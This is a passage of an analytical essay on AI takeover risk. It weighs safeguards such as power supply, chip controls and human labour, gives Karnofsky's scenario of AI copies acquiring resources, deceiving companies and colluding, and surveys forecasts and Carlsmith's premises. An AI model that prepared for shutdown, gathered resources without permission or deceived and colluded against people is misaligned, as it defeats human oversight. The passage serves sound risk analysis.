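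However, a system without repairs or new chips would stop only slowly. Meta's figures imply about one failure per chip every 5.8 years. If each failure permanently disabled one chip and nobody made repairs, a site would lose about 16 per cent of its chips in the first year and 58 per cent within five. Cooling or networking failures could stop it sooner. Losing electricity would stop it as soon as the backup power ran out, so people would have far more control over it through its power supply than through repairs or new chips.

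One reply is that robots could take over the work. They would have to do nearly all of it, from running power stations to making chips, and no such automated supply chain existed in December 2026.

The more immediate problem is that people might keep maintaining the machines themselves. Technicians already repair data centres for wages without knowing what every program on the chips is for. A system that could earn money or persuade people would not need robots to do this work. Its dependence on people protects them only if the workers it relies on recognise the danger and jointly refuse to maintain it.

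Machines could also need people without leaving them in charge. Butler's comparison with horses is less comforting than it sounds, because farmers looked after their horses while they needed them but gave them no say in running the farm, and kept far fewer once they had tractors.

### The checkpoints argument

Richards and his co-authors also argued that people would have many chances to intervene before a superintelligence could threaten them. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, set this out as a formal argument:

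1. A dangerous superintelligence would have to pass several checkpoints.
2. These include people's decisions to build it, give up control of the resources it needs, automate the whole economy and give it access to weapons of mass destruction, as well as their ability to switch it off.
3. At each checkpoint, people have an opportunity to prevent or reduce the danger.
4. People can therefore prevent the catastrophe by making the right decisions.

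The simplest argument, from the psychologist Steven Pinker, is that people who fear a "Doomsday Computer" should not build one. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, suggested in 2016 that people would notice the danger and turn the computers off. He has since said that AI could threaten human survival, though mainly because people might misuse it.

Swoboda and colleagues doubt that any checkpoint would still work once a superintelligence existed. By definition it would be better than people at planning and persuasion, so it could acquire money and other resources without permission and prepare for a shutdown. They think the decision whether to build it is a more promising checkpoint, but only if people can recognise a dangerous system beforehand and agree not to build it. When the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, called for a six-month pause in 2023, no leading AI laboratory joined.

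Their reply is convincing for a system that already meets Bostrom's definition, but less so for an earlier system that might be dangerous but still make mistakes that people notice. Being good at planning also doesn't give a system equipment it lacks. A superintelligence in one isolated building would still stop if somebody cut the power, so it would have to persuade or deceive someone first.

The number of checkpoints matters less than whether they can all fail for the same reason. If people have an independent, even chance of stopping a system at each of five checkpoints, the system passes all five about 3 per cent of the time. If there is also a 20 per cent chance that nobody recognises the danger, the system passes all five about 23 per cent of the time, and extra checkpoints cannot bring that below 20 per cent.

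### How long each safeguard would last

The most capable models will probably stay at large, known sites for the rest of the decade, because computing is concentrated among a few owners. The five largest owners' share of computing was still rising at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI doubts that decentralised training will reach frontier scale before 2030. Kryś and colleagues also expect the large companies to stay ahead, because they can adopt any useful method that decentralised projects invent.

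Satellite detection will stop working much sooner for models as capable as those of late 2026. At a third of their rated speed, 10,000 H100s would take about six months to perform 10²⁶ operations. A site at the limit of reliable detection could therefore already have trained most of that year's Claude models, if its owner knew Anthropic's methods. If training methods become three times as efficient each year and chips do 40 per cent more computing per watt, the effective compute available from 10 megawatts grows about fourfold a year. By about mid-2028, six months of training at such a site could match GPT-6 Astra's training run.

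Control over new chips should last longer, because Koopmanschap and Barten do not expect anyone to be able to build a secret factory for advanced AI chips in the next few years. Such control does not affect chips already sold. Controls built into the chips could help, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites an estimate that they would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. If work began at the end of 2026, they would become common between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Ansari warns that chip-making may not stay concentrated in so few companies for much longer than that. In the meantime, governments would have to rely on inspectors and cameras.

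Keeping a model's weights secret works only until somebody publishes or steals them. After that, authorities can restrict large-scale use but cannot get the copies back.

The need for human labour will probably outlast the other safeguards, because replacing workers would take robots throughout the supply chain. But it could stop being a useful way to stop an AI system much earlier, if the workers are unaware of the danger or would rather keep their pay.

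## Whether machine takeover is more likely than other catastrophes

Machine takeover is probably more likely than any natural disaster to end human control over society's future. It is harder to compare with nuclear war or an engineered pandemic, because the answer depends on how fast AI improves and on which outcome people compare. Three outcomes are easy to mix up:

- Extinction means that nobody survives.
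- Catastrophe, in most recent forecasts, means that more than 10 per cent of people die within five years.
- Loss of control, the outcome of a takeover, can happen even if nobody dies.

Sienicki and Sienicki call a loss of control permanent only if people have no realistic way to regain their influence. A takeover that left everyone alive would be neither an extinction nor a catastrophe by these definitions. But takeover has an advantage in any ranking of threats to human control because it ends that control by definition, while a war or a disease would also have to destroy the survivors' ability to run their own affairs.

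### Why some people rank takeover first

An AI system that worked against people could observe their defences and try something else. An asteroid cannot change course to avoid a rocket built to deflect it, and a virus can mutate but cannot plan. *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes* adds that AI can copy itself, as a disease does, and that AI systems can learn to coordinate, as hostile groups of people do. Nuclear war also involves intelligent opponents, but both sides risk losing their own cities, and the missiles are not aimed at survivors afterwards.

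The danger from AI may also grow each year. RAND researchers who assessed six global hazards in 2024 expected the risk from asteroids, comets and supervolcanoes to stay constant, while AI systems become more capable every year. If one hazard has a constant risk of 0.1 per cent a year and another starts at 0.01 per cent but doubles every five years, the second overtakes the first after about 17 years. Better safety methods could slow or reverse the growth in risk from AI, even as systems become more capable.

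People also have strong reasons to build AI. Companies want customers to use it as widely as possible, whereas nobody profits from an asteroid strike, and governments with nuclear weapons hope not to fire them. According to Rose Hadshar, some participants in a 2022 forecasting tournament argued that people would give AI control of critical systems because it would be so much more efficient. Others replied that people would see the danger and refuse.

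Survivors might have fewer places to hide from a hostile AI than from other hazards. According to *Extinction of the human species*, a catastrophe causes extinction only if it kills virtually everyone, everywhere people live, and leaves the rest unable to support themselves or have children. A remote island offers some protection from a disease, but an AI that controlled ships and aircraft could reach it. Some tournament participants doubted that an AI would do this, because killing people in remote places would take a lot of effort and gain it little. This hardly matters for takeover, because a few free people on an island would not control society's future.

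All four reasons explain why a hostile AI would be unusually dangerous. Only the one about incentives is relevant to whether such an AI will exist. Incentives make powerful AI more likely, but this does not show that the AI would turn against people.

### Winning by numbers

Holden Karnofsky argued that AI systems could defeat humanity without being much smarter than people. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a post on his blog Cold Takes, he imagined an AI that could do anything a person can do remotely from a computer. Using figures from Cotra's biological anchors report, he calculated that its developer could run several hundred million copies of it for a year with the same computing power used to train it.

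There would be more than 100 times as many AI copies as people in the US armed forces, equal to 5 to 10 per cent of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money, rent more chips and find ways to run more copies on each chip, until they numbered in the billions. If they worked together against people, they could have a good chance of winning, much as a huge population of skilled people on another planet might if they attacked through the internet.

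The starting number of 300 million copies is probably too high for the AI of 2026. If each copy needs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, the central estimate for a human brain, running them all for a year would take about 10³¹ FLOP. The compute used to train GPT-6 Astra was about a ten-thousandth of that, enough to run only about 30,000 copies for a year. If human-level AI arrives through better methods instead of enormous training runs, its developer will start with a much smaller workforce, though the developer could expand it by renting chips.

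Karnofsky argued that AIs could prepare before people tried to unplug their servers. They might persuade or pay people to rent property for them, or pretend to do a company's work while using its computers for their own purposes. He also rejected the idea that competing companies' AIs would keep one another in check, because this would fail if the AIs sided with one another against people.

That last step is the least certain. Current agents sometimes collude, but they struggle to cooperate for long with peers that have different goals, and systems from rival developers might have little in common. Karnofsky set aside the question of why AIs would attack. He therefore makes takeover without superintelligence easier to imagine, but his case that it could succeed assumes that a large, united and hostile population of AIs already exists.

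### How strong the evidence is for each hazard

People can put an upper limit on natural extinction risk without listing every natural hazard, because humanity has survived all of them so far. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, assumed a constant yearly extinction rate, μ. The chance of surviving for *t* years is then:

P = e^(−μt)

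If μ, the annual probability of extinction, were 1 in 14,000, a species would have only about a one-in-a-million chance of lasting 200,000 years, roughly how long *Homo sapiens* has existed. A rate that high is therefore almost impossible to believe. A less cautious limit rules out any rate that would have given humanity less than a one-in-ten chance of surviving this long.

| Survival record | Chance of surviving that long at the limit | Highest yearly risk | Risk over a century |
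|---|---|---|---|
| *Homo sapiens*, 200,000 years | 1 in a million | 1 in 14,000 | 0.7% |
| *Homo sapiens*, 200,000 years | 1 in 10 | 1 in 87,000 | 0.11% |
| The genus *Homo*, 2 million years | 1 in 10 | 1 in 870,000 | 0.011% |

Only species that survive can do this calculation, which could bias the result. If high extinction rates were normal, the few lucky species that lasted long enough to study fossils would still find a long record of survival. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested several models of this bias. In the model where the ability to do science appeared by chance in a single step, the bias changed the limits by less than a factor of two, because species that developed science in a dangerous world would usually have done so early and would see a short record. The limit fails only if science always takes a long and nearly fixed time to develop, which they consider implausible.

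The same method gives only a loose upper limit on the risk of nuclear war. Two rival countries have had nuclear weapons since 1949 and have gone 77 years without a nuclear war between them. By the one-in-ten standard, that record rules out only a yearly risk above about 3 per cent. The atomic bombings of Japan in 1945 also provide evidence, as do near misses such as the false alarm of September 1983, when a Soviet warning system reported American missiles that did not exist. Pandemics have a longer record, which includes the influenza of 1918 that killed tens of millions of people. Neither record shows how often a nuclear war or a pandemic would kill everyone.

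Takeover has no comparable record, because no AI system has yet been capable of it. Freitas Groff (2023), in *AI Reference Classes*, looked for rates of comparable events, such as one species displacing another, but the result depends on which events count as comparable. Researchers have seen AI systems deceive people in experiments, but this is evidence about one step towards takeover, whereas a nuclear false alarm comes close to nuclear war itself. An estimate for takeover could therefore be too high or too low by a much larger factor than an estimate for natural disasters.

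### RAND's study of extinction

Researchers at RAND asked in 2025 whether an AI could kill everyone if it tried, leaving aside whether it would try. Michael Vermeer, who led the study, described it in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* in Scientific American. The team began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, then tried to disprove it by considering three kinds of attack.

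| Method | Could it kill everyone? | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Probably not | More than 12,000 warheads could not directly hit everyone or contaminate all farmland |
| Engineered diseases | Plausibly, with several at once | Isolated communities would have to be reached too |
| Heating the climate | Yes, with gases much stronger than carbon dioxide | The AI would have to make hundreds of megatons in secret |

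Even a disease that killed 99.99 per cent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer's team thought a few thousand could eventually revive the species. They concluded that extinction could not happen by accident. An AI would need all of the following:

- an aim of causing extinction;
- control of the weapons, factories or other physical systems it required;
- the ability to persuade people to help it and hide what it was doing;
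- the ability to keep operating after society collapsed.

The team thought somebody could plausibly build an AI with all four, perhaps without meaning to. In *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, the Existential Risk Observatory, a group that campaigns on such dangers, objected that an AI that had already taken control would not need to hurry and could kill survivors over years or centuries.

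This reply is sound, but it assumes that takeover has already happened. RAND's obstacles are good reasons to think extinction is less likely than catastrophe. They are weaker evidence against loss of control, because an AI could govern people without killing them, and then it would not need an extinction plan or the ability to manage without human workers.

### What forecasters have said

*Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (2008), an early survey of many hazards by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, asked participants at an Oxford conference for their best guesses about disasters before 2100. Sandberg and Bostrom warned readers to take the results "with a grain of salt", partly because they left out blank answers, some of which might have meant zero.

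The Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger exercise called the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. From June to October 2022, 169 participants made forecasts and tried to persuade one another. Some were experts in AI, nuclear weapons, diseases or related fields. Others were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions about events up to about two years ahead. The Institute published the results in 2023 and introduced them in *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*.

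These are the median forecasts for extinction by 2100. The tournament's definition also covered a fall in the population to below 5,000.

| Forecast | Who answered | AI | Nuclear war | Engineered disease | All causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford, 2008 | Conference participants | 5% | 1% | 2% | 19% |
| Tournament, 2022 | Superforecasters (88 on AI) | 0.38% | 0.074% | 0.01% | 1% |
| Tournament, 2022 | Experts in each field (29 on AI) | 3% | 0.55% | – | 6% |

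The estimate for AI is higher than the estimate for nuclear war in every row, although the Oxford participants gave weapons built with molecular nanotechnology the same 5 per cent as AI. Even the superforecasters' low estimate for AI is higher than the one-in-ten limit on natural extinction, which is 0.11 per cent a century.

The order changes for mass death. The Institute's 2026 figures come from a survey of its expert panel in May and June of that year, described in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. In the slow scenario, AI is still a capable assistant in 2030, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical tasks by then.

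| Forecast for 2100 | Wording | AI | Nuclear war | Engineered disease | All causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford, 2008 | At least 1 billion dead | 5% | 10% | 10% | – |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Over 10% of people die within five years | 2.13% | 4% | 0.8% | 9% |
| Experts, 2022 | Same | 12% | – | – | 20% |
| Experts, 2026, slow AI progress | Same | 2% | – | – | – |
| Experts, 2026, rapid AI progress | Same | 10% | – | – | 15% |

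The superforecasters thought a nuclear catastrophe was nearly twice as likely as an AI catastrophe, but that human extinction from AI was five times as likely as from a nuclear catastrophe. Dividing their medians suggests they expected roughly one AI catastrophe in six to end in extinction, compared with one nuclear catastrophe in 54. The gap between the two catastrophe risks was wider for the period up to 2030, when they put the chance of a nuclear catastrophe at 0.5 per cent and an AI catastrophe at 0.01 per cent.

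The 2026 panel's answers depended heavily on the speed of AI progress. The Institute calculated the share of all catastrophic risk that each expert attributed to AI. The median was about 30 per cent in the slow scenario and 67 per cent in the rapid one. If one of these two scenarios must happen and nuclear risk stays at the superforecasters' 4 per cent, AI becomes a greater risk than nuclear war when the rapid scenario has more than a 25 per cent chance. This calculation combines estimates from two groups and ignores everything between slow and rapid progress, but it shows how much the ranking depends on how fast AI is expected to advance.

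Some estimates use a broader outcome that includes loss of control. In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord gave his own figures for events that would destroy humanity's long-term potential. The 2023 figures come from a survey of AI researchers described in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026).

| Estimate | Who answered | Wording | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
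| Ord, 2020 | Himself | Existential catastrophe by 2120 | AI 10%, engineered diseases 3.3%, nuclear war 0.1%, all causes 1 in 6 |
| AI researchers, 2023 | 1,321 people | Extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" caused by AI | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |

Only Ord compared hazards, and he ranked AI first by a wide margin. The researchers' question combined extinction with disempowerment, so it is unclear which of the two they expected. The mean of their answers is more than three times the median because a minority gave very high figures.

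Some of the highest numbers came from using a much lower threshold for catastrophe. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a late-2025 study in which 272 experts gave 18 out of 24 AI risks more than a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if governments and companies carried on as usual. A million deaths or $100 billion in losses counted as catastrophic, whereas killing 10 per cent of humanity would mean about 800 million deaths.

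Individual researchers gave sharper warnings in September 2026. CBS News reported that a safety researcher at Anthropic put the chance that AI "could kill all humans" at more than 10 per cent, and Tom's Hardware gave the period as the next ten years. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, quotes the AI researcher Paul Christiano as seeing a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control very soon. Although the headline refers to extinction, Christiano's statement is about loss of control. Neither researcher ranked AI against other hazards.

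### Carlsmith's six premises

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Joseph Carlsmith tried to show where an estimate comes from by breaking the danger into steps. The report covers AI systems with advanced abilities that can make plans and understand their own situation. Each probability below assumes that all the earlier premises are true.

| Premise, for the period up to 2070 | Probability |
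|---|---|
| 1. Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% |
| 2. People have strong incentives to build and use them | 80% |
| 3. Systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than attractive ones that sometimes do | 40% |
| 4. Some systems in use seek power and do great damage, for example more than $1 trillion | 65% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
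| 6. The loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying the first five gives 5.4 per cent, his implied estimate for takeover by this route. Including the sixth gives 5.1 per cent. He later raised his overall estimate to more than 10 per cent.

Small disagreements about the premises can lead to very different final results. Raising each of the first five probabilities by ten percentage points gives a result of 12 per cent, while lowering each by ten points gives 1.8 per cent, an almost sevenfold difference.

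Progress in AI also raises the estimate, even without new evidence about AI's goals. Someone who thinks the agents of 2026 prove the first two premises would set both to 100 per cent and get an estimate of 9.9 per cent. The remaining disagreement would be about whether developers can build systems that do not seek power, and whether people could stop the ones that do.

The steps in a takeover story, like the checkpoints for stopping an AI, may share a cause, and treating them as independent then gives too low a probability. This weakens the sceptic's objection that any story with six steps has six chances to fail. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that AI is very hard to control, and that each of six steps then has a 90 per cent chance of happening. In the other 70 per cent of cases AI is easier to control, and each step has a 30 per cent chance. The average chance for any one step is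 48 per cent, and multiplying six of those gives 1.2 per cent. The correct answer is 16 per cent, because when AI is very hard to control, there is a 53 per cent chance that all six steps happen.

Carlsmith's probabilities are conditional, so he avoided this error in principle, though it is hard to imagine that four things have already gone wrong when estimating the probability of the fifth. His chain also leaves out other routes to takeover, such as a gradual handover of power to systems that don't seek it. Nuclear war would also need a long chain of events to end human control. It would have to start, spread across the world, kill most people and prevent the survivors from recovering.

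### How far to trust the forecasts

People who worry about AI are more likely to answer questions about it. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports an example from Harvard University. Before the event, the audience's average estimate of the probability of extinction or severe disempowerment from AI was 50.5 per cent, about three times the AI researchers' average. The audience was also asked a slightly different question, more than two years after the researchers.

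The tournament had a similar problem. About 42 per cent of its experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which treats AI as a major danger, compared with 9 per cent of superforecasters. Readers discussing the Institute's announcement noted that 51 per cent of experts dropped out, compared with 19 per cent of superforecasters, so the experts who stayed may have been unusually interested in the subject.

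Selection cannot explain the whole ranking, because the superforecasters also put AI first for extinction. They may have biases of their own, since many know one another and have discussed forecasting for years. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither group materially changed the other's views in four months of argument.

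Very small probabilities are also hard to express. Members of the public gave estimates of extinction risk about six orders of magnitude lower when the Institute asked for odds, such as 1 in 10,000, instead of percentages. An Institute employee expected a smaller effect on experts and superforecasters, who have more practice with probabilities, but nobody had tested this at the time.

A reader of *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* calculated that the middle 90 per cent of the tournament's participants put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 anywhere from about one in a million to 37 per cent. Well-known researchers differ as much. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates of "doom" from under 0.01 per cent, by Yann LeCun, to 99.9 per cent, by Roman Yampolskiy, though they do not all mean the same thing by the word.

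Nobody can check forecasts for 2100 yet, so the Institute rewarded people for predicting what other participants would say. The superforecasters who did this best gave AI extinction a median probability of 0.088 per cent, compared with 0.38 per cent for superforecasters as a whole. The best-scoring AI experts gave 0.24 per cent, compared with 3 per cent for AI experts as a whole, but there were only five of them. Predicting other people's opinions may also be a different skill from judging the risk from AI.

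In *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the Institute checked some of the short-term forecasts and found that both groups had underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7 per cent to the progress that occurred on four tests, and experts gave 24.6 per cent. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3 per cent chance.

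Across all 38 questions with known answers, the two groups were about equally accurate, and the most accurate people were neither more nor less worried about long-term risks than the rest, so the results don't show that the more worried experts are right about extinction. In a survey after the tournament, superforecasters raised their median estimate of the chance of extinction caused by AI by 2100 from 0.225 to 1 per cent on the assumption that artificial general intelligence arrives by 2070, and AI experts raised theirs from 2 to 6 per cent. Faster progress than they expected should therefore raise both groups' estimates.

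### The case for slow change

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argued in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026) that AI changes society more slowly than it improves. They expect rapid progress to continue and consider AI transformative. But organisations have to rewrite procedures, retrain staff and decide whom to hold responsible before they can use it for important work. The three also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks a computer can check and on open-ended ones.

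If they are right, takeover is less likely in the near future, because AI systems will not quickly receive control of companies, armies and governments. People will also see more failures while the stakes are still limited. Optimists and pessimists on the 2026 panel likewise agreed that fast progress is more dangerous because it leaves less time to adapt, and some expected early disasters to prompt new protections before 10 per cent of humanity died.

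This argument is weakened by the fact that an AI developer does not have to wait for the rest of society. It can give its newest systems broad access to its own computers months before a hospital or a bank adopts them, and a dangerous system could begin a takeover from there. Slow change also does not protect against gradual disempowerment, which could take decades. The argument is therefore stronger against a sudden takeover than against takeover in general. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan still see reason to act, and call society's resilience the most neglected defence against the risks of AI.

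Another complaint is that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI already does. Swoboda and colleagues found no evidence for some critics' suggestion that such talk caused the boom in AI investment, and pointed to the success of ChatGPT as a simpler explanation. Even if the complaint were true, it would be a reason to talk about takeover less, but not evidence that takeover is unlikely.

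### Where the categories overlap

Suppose a terrorist uses an AI model to design a disease that kills a billion people. One forecaster might count this as a pandemic, another as an AI catastrophe, and a third as both. If both categories include it, adding their totals counts the same deaths twice.

A terrorist attack carried out with AI would be misuse rather than takeover, because a person would have chosen the target. Swoboda and colleagues separate misuse from AI that pursues goals of its own. They cite an experiment in which researchers took an AI system built to design medicines and used it to generate thousands of possible chemical weapons. Forecasts of AI catastrophe often combine misuse, accidents and takeover, so they can be too high as estimates of takeover alone. They can also be too low, because they leave out takeovers in which few people die.

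AI can also raise the other risks less directly, such as by destabilizing economies and governments or giving false warnings of a nuclear attack. It may reduce them too, if it helps scientists develop vaccines or protects military computers from intruders. Some members of the 2026 panel thought AI was so closely tied to every other danger that they could hardly imagine a catastrophe that didn't involve it. Others thought nuclear war and natural pandemics remained substantial threats on their own.

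Because these risks overlap, a strict ranking is less useful for deciding what to do. Vermeer recommends fewer nuclear weapons, tighter control of the strongest greenhouse gases and better monitoring for new diseases. Each would make extinction less likely whether the threat came from an AI, a government or, in the case of disease, nature.
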